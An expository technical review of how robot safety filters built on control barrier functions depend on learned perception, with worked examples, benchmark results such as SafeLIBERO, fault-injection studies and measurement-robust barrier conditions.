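# When formal safety guarantees rest on learned perception of the environment

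## How a safety filter works and where perception enters it

A safety filter is software that stands between whatever decides how a robot or vehicle should move and the motors that carry out the decision. The decision may come from a person with a joystick, a route planner or a neural network. Many times a second, the filter checks whether the proposed command could lead to something the designers have ruled out, usually a collision. If it could, the filter sends a different command, as close to the proposed one as safety allows. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, divides every filter into a monitor that judges the command and an intervention scheme that changes it. Both rely on a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking, which has to remain possible at every moment.

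Engineers like the arrangement because they can design the filter without knowing anything about the task, and design the task controller without proving it safe. Not needing a proof for the controller has become valuable now that many task controllers are large neural networks, about which nobody can prove much. A proof is feasible for the filter because it is only a few equations.

The proof, though, applies to a mathematical model in which the obstacles' positions are given. On a real robot, a perception system has to estimate those positions from camera images or depth readings, and that system is usually a trained network. The filter therefore gets its inputs from the same kind of component it was supposed to guard against. How much the proof guarantees for the real robot depends on exactly what it assumes.

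### Safe sets and barrier functions

Control theorists describe a robot and its surroundings by a state x, a list of numbers that suffices to predict what happens next: the robot's position, heading and speed, say, together with the positions of the things around it. Most work on safety filters uses the model

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the command, f describes what the system does without any command, and g describes how the command acts on it. The command must come from a set U that reflects what the motors and brakes can do.

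Hsu and colleagues explain that a robot can be in an unsafe state before it hits anything. A drone in free air, for example, is already unsafe if it is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. A safe set therefore contains no failure states, and from every state in it some choice of commands can keep the system inside for good. A small safe set is easy to find. The set of all collision-free positions in which the robot stands still qualifies, but staying in it means the robot never moves. It is harder to find a safe set large enough to leave the robot useful. The useful behaviour that a filter blocks to keep its guarantee is called conservatism.

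A set is forward invariant, under a given controller, if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as forward invariance. It describes the safe set as C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}, where h is a function of the state. In the simplest cases, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that, for a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, C is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on that boundary, that is, when ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

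For designing a controller, a condition on the boundary alone is awkward, since it restricts nothing until the last moment. Some earlier methods demanded ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which goes too far the other way, because the robot could then never get closer to an obstacle than it already was. A control barrier function (CBF) takes a middle course. The requirement is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted rate of decrease, and at h = 0 what remains is Nagumo's condition. The function h counts as a CBF if at every state at least one command in U satisfies the inequality.

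The main theorem assumes that h is a CBF for the system and that its gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set C. Under these assumptions, any controller that satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h) at every state, and whose output varies smoothly enough with the state (Lipschitz continuity), makes C forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in C never leaves it. With the common choice α(h) = γh, for a positive constant γ, this is because h can fall no faster than an exponential decay, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so it stays above zero if it starts there. Ames and colleagues add that if noise or a modelling error does push the state out of C, the same controllers pull it back.

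### The filtering program

The inequality separates acceptable commands from unacceptable ones. To pick one, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each control step:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The command proposed by the task controller is u_nom, and the left side of the constraint is ḣ written out. If u_nom satisfies the constraint, the program returns it unchanged; otherwise it returns the nearest command that does. Because u enters the constraint linearly, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough to run inside a control loop. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the approach with cars in mind. When there are several obstacles, each usually gets its own constraint and affects the robot only through that constraint.

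The program can fail even with perfect knowledge of the world. If the safety constraint requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver, no solution exists. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem for a restricted class of systems in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. Many implementations let the program violate the constraint at a heavy penalty, which keeps the software running but loses the safety guarantee exactly when it matters. The survey *Physical AI* by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) lists the other conditions: the robot must start in a safe state, the barrier and the model of motion must be valid, and the guarantee must hold under the controller's actual timing. A proof in continuous time does not automatically apply to a controller that samples the world at intervals and acts with a delay.

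The other common way to build a filter is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game against an imagined opponent who controls every disturbance the model allows, such as wind or motor wear. Engineers start from a margin function that is negative exactly on the failure states. Working backwards in time over a grid of states, they compute a value function V, which gives the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from each state if both it and the opponent play optimally. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. The filter passes the proposed command if V would stay non-negative at the next step under every allowed disturbance, and otherwise applies the best evasive command. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six. Where V is smooth, it is also a valid CBF. Like CBF filters,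 reachability filters depend on perception, because their margin function has to encode where the obstacles are.

### From pixels to a constraint

On a real robot, h has to be computed from onboard perception because, as *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) points out, the filter is not given the shapes, positions and velocities of the obstacles. A typical pipeline has five steps, and two recent systems show where learned components affect the result. The filter in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) follows spoken-style instructions, such as staying away from a particular object, and also uses an ordinary laser-scanner map for basic collision avoidance. The system in *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works from a single colour camera.

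The pipeline begins with detection or segmentation, in which a neural network decides which pixels belong to an object and what kind of object it is. Feng and colleagues use two networks. One recognises almost anything that has a name but draws coarse outlines, and the other draws sharp outlines but doesn't match them to the named object. The system keeps a sharply outlined region only if it overlaps enough with the coarse one, and no later step recovers the regions it discards.

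The next step is to obtain depth, the distance from the camera to the surface at each of those pixels. Feng and colleagues measure it with a depth camera. Zhang and colleagues have only colour video, so they use a network trained on 3D reconstruction to infer the geometry. Depth in their system is therefore a learned output, and so, indirectly, is the estimate of where the camera is.

Back-projection turns each pixel into a point in space. For a pixel at image coordinates (i, j) with depth z, the point in the camera's frame is z·K⁻¹(i, j, 1)ᵀ, where the matrix K holds the camera's focal length and optical centre. A rotation and a shift then place the point in the room. This step is plain geometry, so errors in its inputs carry through to the point's position. For example, a depth that is ten per cent too large puts the point ten per cent too far from the camera along its line of sight.

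The system then has to turn the cloud of points into a shape. One option is to fit a simple solid. AEGIS, the robot-arm filter in *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the points. Both navigation systems instead merge the points over time into a grid of small cells that record the distance to the nearest surface. The single-camera system, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the learned labels again at this step. It keeps a list of object classes that count as obstacles, enlarges those obstacles by a margin that depends on the class, and can leave everything else out of the map. Each label also carries a running vote, and a new label replaces it only when the vote turns negative. This suppresses flicker, but it also means that a wrong label with enough accumulated support can persist through several correct frames.

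Finally, Zhang and colleagues set h(x) = d(x), the signed distance from the robot's position to the nearest occupied region of that map, and use its gradient in the quadratic program. The constant in the constraint, which controls how quickly the robot may approach, again depends on the class of the nearest obstacle. The whole loop runs at 10 to 20 cycles a second.

A distance map of this sort is a snapshot and does not by itself contain velocities. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions* notes that several earlier camera-based and depth-based filters assume a static world or keep no history from which to estimate an obstacle's motion. Latent safety filters skip physical shapes and compute the constraint on a network's internal summary of the images. In either case, the program at the end receives a few numbers, which do not show whether a laser measured a distance or a network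 estimated it.

### A robot approaching a wall

The consequences show up in the smallest possible example. A robot drives straight at a wall. Its state is one number, the distance d to the wall, and its command u is the approach speed, so ḋ = −u. The designers want it to keep at least d_min away and choose h = d − d_min. Then ḣ = −u, and with α(h) = γh the barrier condition becomes u ≤ γ(d − d_min). The robot does not have d, however. It has an estimate d̂, and what the filter enforces is

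u ≤ γ(d̂ − d_min)

If d_min = 0.10 m, γ = 1 per second and the task controller always commands 1 m/s, a filter with a perfect estimate does not intervene until the robot is 1.10 m from the wall. It then keeps the robot's speed proportional to the remaining distance to the 0.10 m line, so the robot approaches the line without crossing it.

If the depth reading is 0.15 m too large, the limit becomes u ≤ γ(d + 0.05), which reaches zero only at d = −0.05 m. This stopping point is behind the wall's surface because the error exceeds the 0.10 m margin. About three seconds after the filter first intervenes, the robot hits the wall at 5 cm/s and keeps pushing. The filter computes a positive h throughout. At contact, it still places the robot 0.15 m from the wall, 0.05 m outside the margin.

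The theorem still holds here. It guarantees that the true state stays in the safe set if the inequality holds at the true state, but the filter enforced the inequality at the estimated state, and the estimated state did stay in the safe set. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the estimate as x̂ = x + e(x), where e is an unknown error, and observe that enforcing the standard condition requires exact knowledge of x. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) likewise introduces the quadratic program only for the setting in which the state is known. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, make the same point about the whole system, that a controller that is provably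 safe with a perfect observer has no guarantee once a neural network replaces the observer. The same faulty depth reading also reverses the bonus that Ames and colleagues mention, because the filter would let a robot resting exactly on its 0.10 m line drive into the wall.

Safety proofs still have value when perception is learned. Hsu and colleagues argue that a guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen, and does not mean the system is absolutely safe. With learned perception, one of those conditions, an accurate state estimate, is unproven, and whether it holds changes with the light and the weather.

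### Three errors and what can be done about each

The depth reading in the example is a geometric error, meaning that perception detects the obstacle but gets its position, distance, size or shape wrong. A wider margin can compensate for it. If the reading never overstates the distance by more than e, the robot stops no closer than d_min − e, so a d_min of 0.25 m would have stopped it at least 0.10 m short of the wall. Dean and colleagues' measurement-robust barrier functions tighten the constraint more generally, using a known bound on the error. Tightening the constraint makes the robot more conservative. A robot half a metre wide can fit through a 0.70 m doorway if it keeps 0.10 m on each side, but it needs a full metre if it keeps 0.25 m.

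The form of the error matters as well as its size. If the depth estimate is always 10% too large, instead of 0.15 m too large, the error shrinks as the robot approaches, and the robot stops harmlessly about 0.09 m from the obstacle. But the robot in that example could change speed instantly. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. If it starts to brake when its estimate is 10 m, the obstacle is really 9.1 m away, and the vehicle hits it at about 3 m/s with the brakes fully on. An error that is harmless at walking pace can be serious at higher speeds, so average depth error is a poor measure of safety unless the robot's dynamics are also considered.

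Perception can also miss an obstacle altogether. Miao and colleagues show a simulated road scene in bad weather in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead. If the robot's perception misses the wall in this way, the quadratic program has no constraint for it and passes the 1 m/s command unchanged. The robot hits the wall at full speed, twenty times faster than with the faulty depth reading. Raising d_min does not help, because d_min appears only in the missing constraint. A miss can be treated as an infinite distance error, which no finite margin covers. The task controller is unlikely to help either if it uses the same camera and network, since it will have missed the wall too. Gao and colleagues warn more generally that a shared failure in state estimation can disable the policy and its safeguard together.

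Designers can guard against missed objects by gathering evidence about how often they occur, adding a second sensor that fails in different circumstances, or changing what the robot does by default when it lacks information. Hsu and colleagues prove a result for a robot in a static, unmapped place, where it may only make moves from which it can still brake to a stop within space already identified as free. Under that rule, the robot stops when it lacks information, whereas a filter built on detected objects would let it continue. However, the proof assumes that perception is conservative about what it labels free, so the robot could still hit a wall that a network marks as open floor.

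Occlusion can lead to a collision even when perception makes no mistake. *OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot approaching a blind crossing while a vehicle approaches behind the corner. A conventional filter considers only detected vehicles, so it passes the robot's command. By the time the vehicle comes into view, no command within the robot's limits avoids the collision. For example, a robot travelling at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs one metre to stop. If an obstacle appears 0.8 m ahead, the robot hits it at roughly 0.9 m/s, even if it detects the obstacle instantly and measures the distance exactly. The robot needs more distance if the obstacle is moving towards it, so *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) includes both speeds in its condition for how far the sensors must reach. The paper notes that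 occlusion breaks this condition, because an obstacle can emerge well inside that range.

The filter acted too late even though its information about every visible object was correct. Better networks or a wider margin around visible objects would not have changed that. The robot has to slow down before the corner in case something is hidden behind it, and a safety proof requires an assumption about where hidden objects could be and how fast they could move.

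Which of these types an error belongs to depends on what reaches the filter, and the cause inside the network can be misleading. If a segmentation network outlines only half of a table, the filter receives a table of the wrong size, which is a geometric error. If the geometry is correct but the label is not on the list of obstacle classes, a system that excludes such regions has in effect missed the object. A pedestrian whom the detector finds only in the third frame is a missed object for the first two. The question then is whether enough distance remains to stop, as at the blind corner.

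## Experiments that measure how perception errors become collisions

Researchers have started to measure how often a wrong distance or a missed object leads to a collision, which depends on the robot's speed, its safety margins and the scene. The best-documented case is AEGIS, the robot-arm filter that Hu and colleagues published in December 2025 with a theorem, a public benchmark and a failure rate. Other groups have since tested their own filters on the same benchmark, some using the true obstacle positions instead of estimated ones.

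AEGIS guards a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion commands for the gripper. These models often knock over obstacles while completing the task.

### How AEGIS locates an obstacle

A separate vision-language model receives the instruction and a picture of the scene and names the single most critical obstacle, for instance "red milk carton". An object detector searches the image for that phrase, and AEGIS keeps only the box with the highest confidence. It back-projects the depth readings inside the box into 3D points and merges them with points from a second depth camera behind the scene. To remove stray points, it discards the 20% farthest from the centre of the cloud and keeps the largest cluster among the rest. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses that cluster.

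A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the gripper. The barrier function h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program with one constraint corrects the policy's command 20 times a second. Because there is only one constraint, the filter misses any object that the vision-language model does not name, even one in plain view.

Theorem 1 guarantees that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle. It assumes "accurate safety assessment, precise point cloud filtering, and complete obstacle representation", so that the two ellipsoids strictly enclose the obstacle and the gripper. In effect, it assumes that the networks picked the right object and that the depth points left after filtering describe all of it. The benchmark can help show how often these assumptions hold, which the theorem does not address.

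### The collisions that remain

Hu and colleagues built the benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated household tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle close to the target object and another with the obstacle directly in the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 episodes with randomised object positions, for a total of 1,600.

When the gripper could move but not rotate, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% and the policy's task completion rate from 50.9% to 68.1%. With the full range of motion, the collision-free share rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and the completion rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. The policy completed more tasks partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the object it has to pick up.

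These gains are large for a filter that needs no retraining of the policy, but collisions still occur in 22% and 31% of episodes, or roughly 350 and 500 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute these mainly to perception: AEGIS identified the wrong obstacle, located the obstacle inaccurately, or filtered out so many points that it underestimated the obstacle's size. They add that the filter constrains only the gripper, so other links of the arm occasionally hit something. They do not report how many collisions each cause accounts for.

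The point filtering can break a premise of the theorem even when no network makes a mistake, because it removes a fifth of the points whether or not any of them are stray. For example, a bottle might be 30 cm tall, with a body 20 cm high and 7 cm wide and a neck 3 cm wide. If the depth points cover its outline evenly, with no outliers, most of them lie on the body, so the centre of the cloud is low. The rule then cuts off about 6 cm of the neck and the bottom 2 cm of the body. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points extends somewhat beyond them, to a height of about 26.5 cm, which leaves the last three or four centimetres of the neck outside. The gripper's ellipsoid has some slack, so contact is not certain, but the guarantee no longer applies. If the rule kept every point, though, one stray reading well behind the bottle would inflate the ellipsoid and might block the arm.

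Hu and colleagues also plot h during a run. As the arm approaches the obstacle, h falls but stays above zero, and they conclude that the filter is "reliably translating semantic perception into physical safety". The plot shows only that the solver enforces its constraint, because AEGIS computes h from the ellipsoid it has fitted. If that ellipsoid surrounds the wrong object, h can stay positive while the gripper pushes over the actual obstacle, as happened in the wall example. To expose a perception error, they would have to compute a second h from the simulator's true object shapes and plot it next to the first.

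### The same benchmark with known obstacles

If perception errors cause most of the collisions that remain when a safety filter is used, giving the filter the true obstacle positions should prevent most of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) took the positions from the simulator, and 82.8% of its episodes were collision-free, compared with 77.9% for AEGIS.

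The two methods differ in more than perception, so the difference of five percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of perception errors. AEGIS corrects each command after the policy has produced it. English and colleagues correct a ten-step trajectory while the policy is still generating it, so the arm begins to avoid an obstacle earlier. They also model each obstacle as a sphere. In one scenario their method was collision-free in 46% of episodes, against 78% for AEGIS. They suspect that their approximate shapes understate the clearance some objects need, an error that can occur even when a filter has an object's exact position.

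Other comparisons on SafeLIBERO remove only one part of the perception problem, identifying the obstacle. *WBAG* (2026), which presents a filter for the whole arm and any object it holds, gives its AEGIS baseline the obstacle's identity from simulator data. *VLPSA* (2026), which presents another whole-body filter, uses true labels where a vision-language model would normally name the obstacle. These results do not measure the complete system because they leave out the step at which AEGIS can misidentify the obstacle and guard the wrong object.

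Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the naming step in *Your Model Already Knows*. They found that the policy network has an attention head, a component that weights parts of the image, that concentrates on whichever object the arm is about to handle. Their filter exempts that object and treats every other object it tracks as an obstacle. If the attention head's signal is ambiguous, the filter exempts nothing. A confident but wrong signal would be worse, because the filter would drop the constraint for a real obstacle.

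For comparison, Park and colleagues built an AEGIS-style filter that receives the obstacle's true outline at the start of the episode and never updates it. Averaged over their static scenes, this filter had collisions in 21% of episodes, compared with 27% for the attention-guided filter and 82% for the unfiltered policy. They then added obstacles that move for a second and a half during the episode. The attention-guided filter stayed at 27%, but the filter with the true initial outline had collisions in 71% of episodes, hardly better than the 76% without any filter, because its outline was wrong once the obstacle had moved.

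Park and colleagues attribute their remaining collisions to noise in the depth points, which makes ellipsoids too large or too small, a tracker that can confuse objects when the arm hides them, and a filter that ignores the arm above the wrist. They describe their barrier as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate because it relaxes the condition that would prove two ellipsoids are separate.

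In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) re-ran AEGIS with a different vision-language model and found collisions in 30.8% of static episodes, close to the 31% that Hu and colleagues report for full motion. Agarwal then extended AEGIS from one guarded ellipsoid on the gripper to five, spread over the gripper, wrist and forearm. For a cleaner comparison that changes only the source of the geometry, Agarwal tested both the one-ellipsoid and five-ellipsoid versions with geometry estimated from images and with exact geometry from the simulator.

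| Source of obstacle geometry | Gripper guarded | Gripper, wrist and forearm guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from images | 31.3% | 25.2% |
| Exact, from the simulator | 21.9% | 14.4% |

Agarwal does not say whether the exact-geometry runs used the same static scenes, so the differences between the rows are approximate. They suggest that perfect perception would remove about ten percentage points of collisions with either version. With only the gripper guarded, about 70% of the collisions would remain. The 21% that Park and colleagues measured with true initial outlines, also with only the gripper guarded, supports this. These results are hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' explanation that perception is the main cause and the unguarded arm a minor one.

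Even the best combination in the table had collisions in one episode out of seven, and Agarwal lists several ways the system departs from the theory that could explain them. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid. The filter only approximates how the links will move when the gripper does, and it holds each command for a twentieth of a second. When the quadratic program has no solution, the system executes the policy's original command. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result and claims no guarantee for the deployed system.

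SafeLIBERO counts an episode as a collision if the obstacle shifts by more than a millimetre, whether or not the robot touched it directly. In Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, the simulator recorded contact between robot and obstacle in 82% of the unfiltered episodes counted as collisions, but in only 48% of the filtered episodes counted as collisions. If only recorded contacts are counted, the five-ellipsoid filter reduced collisions from 53.9% to 13.2% of episodes.

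In the static scenes, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed at its task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% when the filter guarded the wrist and forearm. Overall task success did not change significantly, because the unfiltered policy had collisions in many of the tasks it completed.

### How much error a filter tolerates

Agarwal also measured how protection declines as the estimate gets worse. Shifting the obstacle's ellipsoid by 25 mm preserved 92% of the filter's reduction in collisions compared with no filter, and shifting it by 50 mm preserved 73%. The median error of the fitted centres was 21 mm, so on this benchmark a typical geometric error removes little of the filter's protection.

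An outdated estimate does more harm. When the obstacle itself moved 50 mm away from an ellipsoid fixed at the start, only 28% of the benefit remained. In a test where the obstacle travelled 300 mm, the filter's collision rate was 18.4% of episodes with exact geometry and true motion, 20.2% with estimated geometry and true motion, and 22.4% when it also had to track the motion from images. The rate was 30.3% with an estimate frozen at the start, although that version also used a different text prompt for the detector.

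Running the detector again at intervals did not solve the problem. The system accepted a new estimate only if it lay within 50 mm of the last one, so it rejected correct estimates after a large movement. For stationary obstacles, repeated fitting raised the collision rate by almost nine percentage points because the fitted shape varied between frames.

Identification errors were rarer and harder to notice. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, and the filter guarded the wrong object. The overall collision rate was 22.4% with either the model's phrases or corrected ones, so it did not reveal these errors. All six cases involved the object that was hardest for the detector to match to its description. A robot that works around that object every day would encounter the error in far more than 1% of episodes.

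### Deliberately faulty inputs

The benchmark experiments rely on the errors that perception happens to make. Researchers can also insert chosen errors between perception and control, which shows the effect of each kind more directly.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) used a driving simulator to test two conventional controllers, automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, by altering the list of objects each received. Both controllers follow simple rules based on distance and relative speed. Neither has a barrier-function safety proof, so the results concern missed objects in general and do not test a proven filter.

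When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds, collisions followed in 27.3% of highway runs. None occurred in highway driving without the fault. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and a car at 30 m/s covers 18 metres in that time. The delay was longer than the shortest gaps because the controller treated the returning vehicle as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate. A detector that finds the car in 95% of frames could therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on whether the misses are scattered or consecutive.

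Geometric errors had milder effects. Overstating the distance to the vehicle ahead by 20% delayed braking by half a second on average, and the time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of runs. Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, which endangers the drivers behind.

Ganiuly and colleagues also tried remedies that did not change the perception system. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut highway collisions from 27.3% to 9.4% and made journeys 6.8% longer. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false alarms by 63.7%, but such a rule also delays the response to a real obstacle that has just come into view.

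The exact percentages warrant some caution. The emergency brake was set to act when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. In the fault-free runs the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of them. Both the 1.6-second minimum and the 6.1% rate can be right only if the controller's estimates of the time to collision were well below the true values. The mechanism behind the delayed braking does not depend on these numbers.

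Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, applied faults to filters closer to those with formal guarantees. SPARK is a software benchmark for the safe control of humanoid robots. In one of its simulated tasks, a humanoid reaches for a goal among static obstacles. They used this task to compare several filters, including one based on control barrier functions and an older potential-field method, which steers the robot as if obstacles repelled it. In some runs they added random noise to the distances the filters received, and in others they delayed the obstacle data by up to ten simulation steps.

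The ranking of the filters depended on the fault. With noisy distances, the potential-field method performed much worse, while the barrier-function filter remained fairly stable. With delayed data, the potential-field method had the fewest collisions. A filter's robustness to one kind of perception error therefore does not reliably predict its robustness to another.

Ghosh and colleagues call these results preliminary. Some runs also produced repeated messages that the filter's optimisation had no solution, but they did not count how often this happened. The choice of noise also matters. Random noise with an average of zero understates a distance as often as it overstates it, so a filter has frequent chances to recover, whereas the constant 0.15 m error in the wall example left no such chance.

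### A humanoid at a pair of switches

Physical experiments are much smaller. Agarwal's filter also ran on a real tabletop arm, which touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The most detailed recent trial is in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, November 2026). An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms of a humanoid robot in front of two electrical safety switches on a wall. The robot had to operate one switch with a tool on its wrist without touching the other. The switches carried no current.

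The filter kept the tool 5 cm away from the wrong switch and the walls. It located them using the robot's head camera, which measures colour and depth, after a person had marked the relevant image regions by hand for each scene. The software then fitted planes to the depth readings and turned them into boxes, using a preset size for the switch cabinets. The trial therefore tested depth measurement and geometry, but not whether a network can find a switch. The filter would have missed a switch only if the person marking the image had overlooked it.

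The operator completed the switch operation in 10 of 12 rounds and failed in the other two because the tool could not properly reach the target. After each attempt, the operator deliberately steered the tool towards the wrong switch, but the robot never touched it. In 11 rounds the arm retreated automatically. In the other it froze for 61 seconds because the tool had moved past the edge of the box and the software could no longer construct its constraints.

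Liu and colleagues report that the measured gap between tool and boxes never fell below 49 mm. Like the plot of h for AEGIS, that figure describes the distance to the filter's model of the scene. The independent evidence is the operator's report of no contact with the wrong switch. Twelve rounds without an accident are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accident rate as high as 22%. The evidence about perception is even weaker, because the robot captured the scene only twice, once at each standing position, and used each capture for six rounds.

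Liu and colleagues also simulated a related task, pressing a button. The robot completed all nine runs safely with their filter and five of nine without it. The simulated filter used the true geometry, so these runs did not test perception. In four further runs, they moved the button panel and gave the filter either the old or the new position. With the old position, the robot still pressed the button safely after a 30 mm shift but never managed to press it after a 5-degree rotation. Neither of these two runs led to forbidden contact, but they are too few to show that such errors are usually harmless.

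### From test results to accident rates

The accident rate from a perception error is the rate at which the error occurs multiplied by the chance that it leads to a collision. Fault injection measures only the second factor. Ganiuly and colleagues removed the lead vehicle deliberately, so their 27.3% figure does not depend on how often real sensors lose a vehicle for that long. SafeLIBERO has a similar limitation, since its designers put an obstacle near the arm in every episode.

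Recorded drives give some idea of how common dangerous errors are. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three detection systems on two public driving datasets and calculated how hard the car would have had to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical event. In one recording, a detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 16 seconds, but gentle braking of 2.4 m/s² would have been enough at every moment. In another, a detector missed the vehicle ahead for 38 frames, and the braking required reached the limit of what a car can do.

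The share of errors that matter may be even smaller, because the calculation ignores lanes. In one of the datasets, about 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding cases worth examining, but say the measures cannot replace tests in which the vehicle responds to its own perception. In a recording, the car's movements do not depend on what the detector misses.

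More episodes of the same kind would not settle the question either. If a filter completed all 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes without a collision, that would show, at 95% confidence, a collision rate below about one in 530, but only if the episodes were independent. They are not independent, because each scenario repeats the same task and objects 50 times, and perception errors tend to recur with the same objects. Results can also depend heavily on the scenario. English and colleagues report that in one task, AEGIS avoided a collision in every episode with the obstacle in the arm's path, but in only 32% of episodes with the obstacle beside the target. The 1,600 episodes cover only 32 scenarios, so the effective sample size for predicting collisions in new scenes is closer to 32 than to 1,600. Even 32 scenes without a failure would be compatible with failures in 9% of new ones.

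## Proofs that assume a bound on the perception error

If engineers know that the state estimate is never wrong by more than a certain amount, they can build a filter that is safe for every error up to that amount, however often errors occur. The safety proof covers the worst case, so it does not depend on how many episodes a test contains. Dean and colleagues developed this approach in 2020 for estimates from a learned perception system, and much of the later work extends their condition or tries to fix it.

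### The measurement-robust condition

A learned function estimates the state x from an image y, giving x̂ = x + e(x). The theorem assumes that the size of the error e has a known bound ε(y), and this bound may differ from image to image. The true state could then be any state within ε(y) of the estimate, so a safe command has to satisfy the barrier condition at all of them.

Checking every possible state at each control step is hard, so Dean and colleagues check only the estimate and demand a reserve there. The rate of change ḣ has two parts: L_f h = ∇h·f, which is what happens without any command, and L_g h·u = ∇h·g u, which is the effect of the command. Let K_f, K_g and K_α be the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, L_g h and α(h), that is, the most each can change per unit of change in the state. The measurement-robust condition is

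L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(y)(K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

If some command strictly satisfies this condition for every image and estimate that a safe state can produce, h is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The theorem then guarantees that any controller that satisfies the condition and varies smoothly enough keeps the true state in the safe set. The proof must show that ḣ + α(h) is non-negative at the true state x. Since x and x̂ are at most ε apart, the values of ḣ + α(h) at the two differ by at most the subtracted term. The condition makes the value at x̂ at least as large as that term, so the value at x is at least zero and the ordinary barrier theorem applies to the true state.

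The ‖u‖ term is there because uncertainty about where an obstacle lies also makes the command's effect on the distance uncertain, and a stronger command increases that uncertainty. Since ‖u‖ is not linear in u, the filter has to solve a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program. The problem is still convex, and solvers handle it quickly. If εK_g exceeds ‖L_g h(x̂)‖, a stronger command uses up more reserve than it gains, so the robot's motion has to be safe without any command.

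For the robot approaching a wall, most of this disappears. There L_f h = 0 and L_g h = −1 everywhere, so K_f and K_g are zero, K_α is γ, and the condition becomes

u ≤ γ(d̂ − ε − d_min)

The margin grows by ε. With ε = 0.15 m, the depth reading that was 0.15 m too large no longer causes a collision, and the robot stops on its 0.10 m line. If the reading is exact, the robot stops at 0.25 m, and if it is 0.15 m too small, the robot stops at 0.40 m. The filter cannot distinguish these cases, so it keeps the extra distance in all of them.

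### Where the bound comes from

The theorem does not supply ε. Dean and colleagues propose to derive it from the density of the training data, with a bound of the form

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lr + σ/√N

where N is the number of training images recorded at states within a radius r of x, σ grows with the noise in their labels, and L reflects how sensitively images and states depend on each other. Averaging over more neighbours cancels more of the label noise, but a neighbour at a distance is a less exact guide. Suppose that Lr is 0.05 m and σ is 0.5 m. Then 25 nearby images give a bound of 0.15 m and 100 give 0.10 m, and no number of images brings it below 0.05 m unless r shrinks too.

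They also use the formula in reverse, to calculate how many images engineers need at each state from the error the filter can tolerate there. The barrier function determines that tolerance. Training data should be densest where the tolerance is smallest, which is not necessarily where a robot spends most of its time.

The formula is less well supported than the safety theorem. Dean and colleagues motivate it with a simple regression method that averages the labels of similar images, and for that method it holds with high probability at one fixed image. They call the extension to a whole set of states nontrivial. For other learned models they assume errors of the same form, and they note that machine-learning theory usually analyses average errors, whereas the proof needs a bound at every point. The density is also measured only over the variables in the state. If the state includes distance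 but not fog, a thousand images of a wall two metres away in clear air do not limit the error at two metres in fog.

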